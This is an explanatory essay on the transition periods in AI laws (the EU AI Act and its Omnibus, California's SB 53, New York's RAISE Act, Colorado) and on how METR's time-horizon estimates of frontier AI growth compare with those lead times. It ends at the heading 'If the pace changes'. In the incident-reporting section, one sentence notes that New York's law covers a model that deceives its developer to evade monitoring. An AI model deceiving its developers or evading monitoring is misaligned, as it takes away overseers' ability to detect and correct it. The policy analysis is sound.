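# Transition periods in AI regulation and the pace of frontier AI

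## What lies between passing a rule and enforcing it?

A transition period is the time between the day a legislature or agency makes a rule final and the day people have to obey it, plus any extra time the rule allows for products already in use. Most large regulations have one. Firms use it to work out what the rule requires and change their products, and authorities use it to appoint inspectors and write guidance. For most products, the length of the period is largely a question of cost. AI adds a difficulty because the most capable systems at any given time, known as frontier AI, can change a good deal before the period ends. The European Union's AI Act currently sets transition periods of about five months to more than four years.

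### One duty, from adoption to enforcement

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models is a convenient example because each stage, from passage to enforcement, fell on a different day. General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, and include the large language models behind OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The firm that develops such a model and offers it in the EU is its provider. The chapter requires providers to document their models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

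A legislature or agency adopts a rule by making it final. An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament settled its position on 13 March 2024 and the Council approved the text on 21 May 2024, according to the preamble on Springlex, an online edition of EU law. From then on, nobody could change the substance without passing another law. The presidents of both institutions signed the Act on 13 June, and the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published it on 12 July 2024, according to the official database EUR-Lex.

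The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A rule becomes part of the law on the day it enters into force, but it often doesn't bind people until later. *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?*, written by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) for airlines and air traffic bodies, explains that a regulation has legal effects once it is in force but becomes mandatory only on its date of applicability. The early effects can be quite technical. For example, the Commission's five-year power to amend certain details of the AI Act's rules runs from 1 August 2024, a year before any provider had obligations under the chapter on models.

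Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, the chapter's application date. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reprints the announcement by the European Commission, the EU's executive. By then the Commission had published a template for the training-data summary and guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. These are models that can generate language and whose training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The lead time, the period from adoption to application, was a little over fourteen months. Many accounts count from entry into force instead and give twelve months, so figures for two laws are comparable only if both use the same starting point.

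The Commission could not fine a model provider that ignored its duties until a year after those duties began to apply. Article 113, the Act's list of dates, is reproduced from the official text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It brought the chapter on models forward to August 2025, but left Article 101, on fines for model providers, and the chapter containing the Commission's powers of investigation on the general date, 2 August 2026. That day was therefore the enforcement date, from which an authority may investigate or penalise breaches. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*.

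Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have even longer, until 2 August 2027, to comply. This is a grace period, extra time that only existing products or firms receive. Its cut-off date, the date by which a product must exist or be on the market to qualify, is 2 August 2025. Under EU law, a model is placed on the market when anyone first makes it available in the Union.

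Laid end to end, the stages take more than three years.

| Date | Stage for model providers | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Adoption | – |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication | 7 weeks |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | 10 weeks |
| 2 August 2025 | Application date, and cut-off date for the grace period | 14 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement date | 26 months |
| 2 August 2027 | Grace period ends for older models | 38 months |

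A grace period is a temporary form of grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a new rule. Grandfathering can also be permanent. The same Act has an exemption with no end date for many high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, or as safety components of products. Most of those on the market before their duties apply stay exempt unless someone significantly changes their design.

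A phase-in sets different application dates for different duties or different firms. The AI Act as a whole is a phase-in. Its first bans applied in February 2025, and the last high-risk duties are due to apply in August 2028, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### How much notice the law requires

Legislators choose most of these intervals freely. EU law, American law and trade law have general rules about notice, but the notice periods are short and each rule can be avoided.

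An EU legislative act enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication, under Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016 consolidated text). The AI Act specifies the usual twentieth day, so it entered into force on 1 August after being published on 12 July.

The European Union can bring a law into force sooner than the default twentieth day after publication, as it did with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation amended the AI Act and, among other changes, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Many of those duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Official Journal did not publish the amendment until 24 July. By default, it would have entered into force on 13 August, and firms would have had to obey duties for eleven days that legislators had already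 decided to postpone. The European Union instead chose 27 July, the third day after publication, "as a matter of urgency". The twenty-day default covers only entry into force, and Article 297 does not specify how long firms should have between that date and the date a duty binds them.

American law sets a minimum delay before federal agency rules take effect, but not before statutes do. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency to publish a substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The requirement does not cover policy statements, interpretive rules, or rules that grant an exemption or lift a restriction. An agency can also shorten the period if it finds good cause and publishes its reasons with the rule. The section does not apply at all to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters of public contracts,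 grants and benefits.

For major rules, broadly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the wait is longer. The Congressional Review Act, in the text that the government's publishing service govinfo provides, delays them until 60 days after Congress receives the agency's report on the rule or after the rule's publication, whichever is later. The 60 days give Congress time to pass a resolution of disapproval, which kills the rule and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. Firms get the time as a by-product, and they spend it not knowing whether the rule will survive. An agency can avoid the wait, even for a major rule, if it finds good cause to issue the rule without the usual public notice and comment. The President can also waive it by executive order in four situations:

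- an imminent threat to health or safety, or another emergency;
- the enforcement of criminal law;
- national security;
- a rule under a statute that implements a trade agreement.

An American effective date is closer to entry into force than to application. Agencies often add a later compliance date, and neither Act specifies how much later it must be. The Acts also don't bind Congress when it legislates, or the state legislatures, which have written most American AI law so far.

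The longest general minimum comes from trade law. Article 2.12 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation (a mandatory product requirement) and bringing it into force, so that foreign producers can adapt. Ministers meeting in Doha defined this interval in the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001) as normally at least six months, unless waiting that long would be ineffective in fulfilling the regulation's legitimate objectives.

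Governments have lost trade cases for bringing a rule into force too soon after publishing it. When the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, it left less than six months between the two steps. Indonesia, which exports clove cigarettes, complained, and a WTO panel found that the short interval breached the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The Appellate Body upheld that finding in 2012. It is less clear how far the requirement applies to AI, because the agreement covers goods. It fits a medical device with an AI component well, but it fits rather badly when people use a language model over the internet.

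The model providers had 386 days between the AI Act's publication and its application to them. That is about twice the WTO's six months and more than six times the longest American minimum, so notice rules explain very little about why AI transition periods are as long as they are. They matter more for how fast a government could act if it wanted to. The EU could act within days. An American agency would normally need to find good cause, which can exempt it from both the 30-day and the 60-day wait. The WTO's six months, set by ministers at Doha, also has an exception for regulations that would fail if they came late.

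### Two problems with the wait

AI capability keeps growing while firms wait for a rule to apply. A duty that legislators wrote for the models of 2024 took effect for providers in 2025 and could be enforced with fines only from 2026. By then the rule may address older risks and miss new ones, or its thresholds may classify models in ways nobody intended.

In recital 179 of the AI Act, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the law that give the reasons for it, the EU's legislators justify the early date for model providers by the "rapid pace of technological advancements" and the pace at which people were adopting the models. Parliament and the Council also had to add the chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating over the Commission's 2021 proposal, as the European Parliament recounts. They could do this by amending the draft, but a similar change after adoption would take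 a new law.

In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through the Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, citing technological and societal developments since the Act's adoption. The Council approved the bans on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the Act's general application date, and they began to apply on 2 December. This is fair evidence that a rule can need amending before most of it applies. It is weaker evidence that advances in AI capability create that need, because apps that undress people in photographs existed well before 2024, and much of what had changed was how many people used them.

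The other problem is anticipation, in which firms change their behaviour before a rule takes effect because they expect it. This can begin even before the rule is adopted. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments first, and the AI Act was public as a draft for three years. Firms that follow policy closely therefore have more warning than the lead time suggests.

Regulators want some early compliance. Recital 178, in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, encourages providers of high-risk systems to start complying voluntarily during the transitional period. The AI Pact, described in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, invites firms to take on the Act's key obligations ahead of time. This encouragement is not evidence that firms have complied early, and doing so costs money that slower competitors do not yet have to spend.

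Firms can also use a transition period to push for a longer one. Before August 2025, about fifty companies in the EU AI Champions Initiative asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act's rollout, ActuIA reported. The duties for model providers still took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties, officially because technical standards and national authorities were late. A firm watching both outcomes would reasonably conclude that dates in AI laws may change, and would budget for compliance accordingly.

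The AI Act's cut-off date also rewards providers for releasing models before it. A provider that placed a model on the EU market on 1 August 2025 has until August 2027 to bring it into line, while one that released a similar model a day later had to meet the same duties immediately. The Act does not stop providers from timing a release to gain those two years.

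## How long do current AI laws give firms, and what takes the time?

Governments have given AI firms from five weeks to more than four years to prepare for new rules. China's 2023 measures on generative AI gave the least time, and the EU's duties on AI inside regulated products such as medical devices give the most. The table counts from adoption, which for an American state law is the day the governor signs it, and rounds to the nearest month. "Binding" includes laws that do not yet apply.

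| Rule | Adopted | Applies from | Lead time (months) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: first bans | 21 May 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 8 | Binding |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 14 | Binding |
| EU AI Act: marking AI-generated content | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 26 | Binding |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring, original date | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 26 | Replaced |
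| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, current date | 21 May 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 42 | Binding |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, original date | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 38 | Replaced |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, current date | 21 May 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 50 | Binding |
| EU Omnibus: bans on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 5 | Binding |
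| California: SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 | Binding |
| New York: RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 12 (9 from the amendment) | Binding |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 8 | Binding |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 13, with at least a further year before fines | Binding |
| China: generative AI measures | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 1 | Binding |
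| China: labelling measures | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 6 | Binding |
| United States: White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 | Voluntary |
| United States: SAFE AI Act | Not adopted | – | 18 for most measures | Proposed |

Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* lists the AI Act's original dates, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the current ones. The Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026, the day the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it, but the text was final once the Council approved it on 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, which can't be right because the regulation records Parliament's vote on 16 June.

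California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It took effect about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and its first version would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. An amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as giving developers more time to assess their revised obligations.

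Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But she and legislative leaders had already agreed on the changes when she signed the original bill in December, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). So for the whole twelve months, developers who followed the bill knew roughly what was coming.

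Colorado's timetable has been much less stable. Its 2024 AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but this was delayed to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Less than seven weeks before that date, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, and the 2024 Act never took effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Firms had two years to prepare for the 2024 Act but under eight months to prepare for its replacement.

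Firms had more than five weeks' warning of China's generative AI measures, because the government had published a draft in April 2023. China's labelling measures are more useful to compare with the EU's AI Act, which has a similar duty to label AI-generated content. The Chinese measures took six months to apply, compared with 26 for the EU's duty. China published a mandatory technical standard for the labels alongside the measures, so firms had the specification from the start.

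In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

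Most of the long lead times apply to duties that a firm can't meet alone. A developer can write a safety framework on its own, but the maker of a high-risk system may need a technical standard to follow, an assessor to approve the result and a national authority to approve the assessor.

### Waiting for standards

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to specify what to measure, how to measure it, and what to document. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the Official Journal. A firm that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Firms may ignore the standards, but then they have to interpret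 the law themselves and defend their interpretation.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, and they missed that one too. According to the European Parliament, one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still under development that month, more than three years after the request.

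Part of the explanation may be that the request came a year before the AI Act was adopted. Drafters spent that year writing standards for a law whose text Parliament and the Council could still change. European standards also need agreement among national standards bodies, and the ones for the AI Act had to suit products as different as hiring software and medical devices.

The original plan gave firms about fifteen months between the April 2025 deadline for standards and the first high-risk duties on 2 August 2026. But the standards ran late, and the duties would have taken effect two months before the first standard. The European Union postponed the duties, citing the late standards, delays in setting up authorities, and missing guidance.

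The postponement restores less of that margin than it appears to. Providers of systems for hiring or credit scoring would have needed the full set of standards by early September 2026 to have fifteen months again before 2 December 2027. Makers of regulated products would still get fifteen months if the remaining standards arrived by May 2027.

For general-purpose models, the Commission used a code of practice instead. Independent experts began drafting it at the end of September 2024, with comments from AI companies, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it a little over nine months later, on 10 July 2025. That was still after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and it left providers about three weeks before their duties began.

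The code offers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the provider gets no presumption of conformity. The recitals to the Omnibus describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Commission nevertheless presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliament notes that, by October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

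Fairly few companies make general-purpose models, and their products are similar, so the code's nine months are not a fair measure of how fast the high-risk standards could have been written. Still, the comparison suggests that legal certainty takes time. Model providers got usable instructions before their duties applied, but they had to show that those instructions were good enough.

### Assessors, authorities and guidance

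Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body, before they go on sale. Among the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists, only biometric systems such as facial recognition can need one. Whether a product needs one depends on the existing safety law for that type of product. A national authority must designate each notified body, so a government has to set up that authority before any assessor can start examining systems.

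The AI Act's original timetable allowed time to set up authorities and notified bodies. The provisions on them applied from August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were due. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, national governments were late in setting up both.

Late standards can also create more work for assessors. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system may do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards. If the standards don't exist, a notified body has to assess the system.

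The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation. Under the amended articles in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an assessor can submit a single application covering both product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for it. Assessors already designated under product law may also check high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the product duties apply. It therefore helps manufacturers who seek assessment early, but those who wait will need an assessor designated under the AI Act.

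Official guidance often comes very late. The Commission published its guidelines on the AI Act's first bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The Omnibus sets firmer deadlines for high-risk systems:

- By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law, a year before the product duties apply.
- By 2 August 2027, it must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection.
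- By 2 September 2027, it must publish guidance on post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a system performs after sale. The duties for sensitive uses apply three months later.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to the August 2027 decision on overlapping duties, and they can extend that period by another three. A manufacturer may therefore not know its exact duties until February 2028, which would leave six months to prepare.

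Colorado set no interval between the deadline for detailed rules and the start of firms' duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the same day firms must start to comply. The attorney general's department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and kept the January date, but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms came into compliance.

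Technology and banking groups objected to the tight schedule, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, for at least twelve months from publication of the final rules. The letter offered a grace period from enforcement or staged dates as alternatives. Crenshaw argued that a promise of lenient enforcement doesn't bind the attorney general later and gives firms nothing definite to plan around.

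The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but its complaint about the order of events is a good one. Firms can't design a notice around rules that are still in draft, though they can prepare for the duties in the statute. The department may have no power to grant a delay, since the January date is in the statute. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the deadline as 1 January.

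The White House Accord follows a similar order. Companies must hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before minimum standards for the internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

Lead times can be much shorter when counted from the day firms had final instructions. Providers of general-purpose models had fourteen months by the usual count, but only about three weeks with the finished code. Colorado's eight months could shrink to nothing if the attorney general uses all the time the statute allows. California gave developers only three months, but they could use all of that time because SB 53 itself set out their main duties.

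### The firms' own work

The best official estimate of how long firms need for high-risk duties comes from a proposal the Commission made in November 2025. The duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Providers of systems for sensitive uses would then have had up to six months to comply, and makers of regulated products up to twelve. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

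If six and twelve months are about right, the firms' own work takes less than a quarter of the current lead times of 42 and 50 months. Most of the rest is time for others to produce what the firms need. The estimate is rough, partly because sensible firms start before the last standard is out, and partly because such figures result from political bargaining. The Omnibus also gave providers of existing generative systems extra time to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission and the Council wanted six months, Parliament wanted three, and they settled on four in what Cuatrecasas describes as a last-minute agreement.

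Firms first have to find out which of their systems the law covers. A large employer or bank may have bought dozens of tools from different suppliers, and whether a tool counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. They then have to document those systems, which is quick if the developers kept good records and slow if someone has to reconstruct how a three-year-old system was trained.

Some requirements apply to how a system was built. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must meet quality criteria, so a provider whose data fall short may have to collect more and retrain. Checking for bias can also require sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The AI Act allows providers to use such data, but this permission was originally in the same part of the Act as the high-risk duties, so it would have taken effect on the day the checks were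 supposed to be finished. The European Union used the Omnibus to move the permission to a separate article so that providers could do the checks "in preparation for compliance".

Firms also depend on one another to comply. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. Colorado requires developers to describe their tools' training data, limitations and proper use to the businesses that deploy them, which need the descriptions to explain decisions to the people affected. In Colorado, the developers' and deployers' duties both start on 1 January 2027, so a business whose developer delivers on the last permitted day has no time to use the descriptions before its own duties begin.

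Human review may be the hardest part of Colorado's law to prepare for. People who get an adverse decision can ask for a person to reconsider it, to the extent that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, access to the relevant evidence and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply default to the software's output. A company that automatically screens thousands of job applicants may have to hire and train reviewers, and it can't easily estimate how many it needs until requests arrive.

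Engineering work can be fairly quick if the duty is narrow. The Omnibus gave firms five months to comply with its bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Providers whose systems could foreseeably produce such material need reasonable safeguards, and the recitals suggest cleaning training data, training models to refuse, and filtering outputs. Many providers already had some of these safeguards. Five months was probably enough to improve existing filters, though it would be far too short for the full set of high-risk requirements.

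### Duties that need little preparation

Reporting incidents needs much less preparation than building a compliant system. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The report must cover what happened, when, and whether it involved use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York gives 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and requires a "short and plain statement" of the incident, with its date and the reasons it qualifies. A developer needs staff who can recognise a reportable incident and someone with the authority to send the report, which most companies could arrange in weeks.

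Detecting the incidents can be much harder. New York's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The tools for detecting such behaviour are still imperfect. But New York's deadline starts only when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer can therefore report the incidents it notices now and improve its monitoring later.

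Governments may need more time to prepare than developers. California's Office of Emergency Services has to set up a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for summaries of risks from internal use, according to the bill text from the law firm Sidley. New York is creating an office for the RAISE Act within its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The SAFE AI Act would create a new regulator in the US Commerce Department, which would probably need the Act's 18-month transition period to hire evaluators at least as much as companies would need it to prepare.

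Publishing a safety framework is also quick for the largest developers, because they already have one. New York's legislators wrote in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry practice. Under the Act, developers can also use an existing model card, the technical document published with a new model, as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A company writing its first framework would need longer, but the framework duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford the staff.

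Firms shouldn't need years to tell people that AI plays a part in a decision about them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers, banks and others that use high-risk systems for such decisions to inform the people concerned. This duty needs no harmonised standard, but the Omnibus postponed it by sixteen months along with the technical requirements. There is a case for delaying them together, since a business must know whether its system is high-risk before it can send the right notice, and a single date is easier to follow. Colorado's law defines its covered tools differently, but it requires a similar notice less than eight months after the governor signed it.

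## How much does frontier AI change during a transition period?

Over a twelve-month lead time like New York's, the software tasks that the best AI models can do become roughly ten times as long. That figure is based on a growth rate that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). An older estimate of the growth rate implies that the tasks become about three times as long. Both estimates come from tasks that are tidier than most real work, and neither measures risk. They are still a good place to start, because few measures of AI progress span enough years to give a growth rate.

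### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks and averaged the times of their successful attempts. Then they had each AI model try each task about eight times.

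Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at around a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results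 on the rest.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most uses. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter when models had to succeed 80% of the time. The people they timed were also new to each project. On a sample of METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3 model, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

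The newer figure doesn't show that progress sped up in 2026. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it also calculated doubling times for the period since 2024. Even on the old tasks, the doubling time was 109 days, or 3.6 months, and on the new ones it was 89 days. The seven-month figure is an average that includes several slower years. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI capability accelerated at around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out in 2024.

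### The growth formula

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times during a lead time of L months. The growth factor is therefore:

growth = 2^(L/d)

The table applies this to five periods from current and proposed laws.

| Months | Example | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | California's SB 53 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
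| 12 | New York's RAISE Act | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 16 | EU postponement of high-risk duties for uses such as hiring | 22 times | 4.9 times |
| 18 | Most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 | EU grace period for older general-purpose models | 102 times | 11 times |

Which doubling time is right hardly matters for a short lead time, but it matters a great deal for a long one, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor. Over the 50 months that the EU gives makers of regulated products, the formula gives a growth factor of about 140 at the slower pace and 15,000 at the faster one. Neither number is a sound basis for planning, and legislators who set a four-year lead time can't know what AI will be able to do at the end of it.

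Postponements also multiply growth. With the EU's sixteen-month delay, firms and regulators see 5 to 22 times the growth they would have seen by the original date.

### Does the formula fit the record?

The AI Act's completed lead time for general-purpose models provides a fairly clean test of the formula. OpenAI released GPT-4o eight days before the Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024. By the time the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, o3 was available. METR ran both models on the same tasks with the same software, and estimated horizons of 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 119 minutes for o3. The horizon grew about 24-fold during the lead time, while the formula gives 16-fold growth at the faster pace and about 4-fold at the slower one.

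That overstates how much harder the tasks became. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4o to o3 was within this easier range, and only the last factor of four, from 30 minutes to two hours, was clearly above it.

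Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their finding also matters less for recent models, whose horizons are all well over 30 minutes.

The other obvious comparison is between March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, and November 2026, when it was 27 hours. That is 27-fold growth in twenty months, or a doubling every 4.2 months. The formula would have predicted 47-fold growth at the faster pace and 7-fold at the slower one, so the actual growth falls in between. But a trend based on two points is unreliable, and starting instead from o3 in April 2025, at about two hours, gives a doubling time of roughly five months.

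The task sets also differ. METR warned that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 27-hour figure comes from new tasks. Changing the tasks can change the results for the same model. In January's revision, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks in January's set that were thought to take eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

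*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error that large affected only the new tasks, the doubling time since March 2025 could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.6 months. Growth since then was fast by any reasonable reading, but this comparison can't confirm the 3.6-month figure specifically.

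### Real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. Results from ordinary work are much less impressive, though they have also improved quickly.

OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions using software tools. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

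The agents' percentages also suggest a growth rate close to METR's. They fall by about ten points when the length of a task doubles, and they rose by 22 or 23 points over seven months. That rise offsets about two doublings in length, or one every three and a half months. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and people may give agents different kinds of work as the agents improve.

The technology writer Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam uses a success rate of 80% and calculates that estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At that success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The disagreement over growth may come partly from the choice of success rate. Someone who wants to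 leave an agent unsupervised should care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one, and the figures in the table are probably too high for that purpose.

Models do worst where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs had still improved somewhat, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

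People working with AI may also gain less than the horizons suggest. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. Researchers randomly gave them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain for one upgrade, but a single task can't show how much faster research as a whole would go.

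The growth factors are therefore most relevant to rules about hacking or AI doing AI research, because those activities resemble METR's tasks. They are a poor guide to how much a system for screening job applicants will change before the EU's high-risk duties apply.

### If the pace changes

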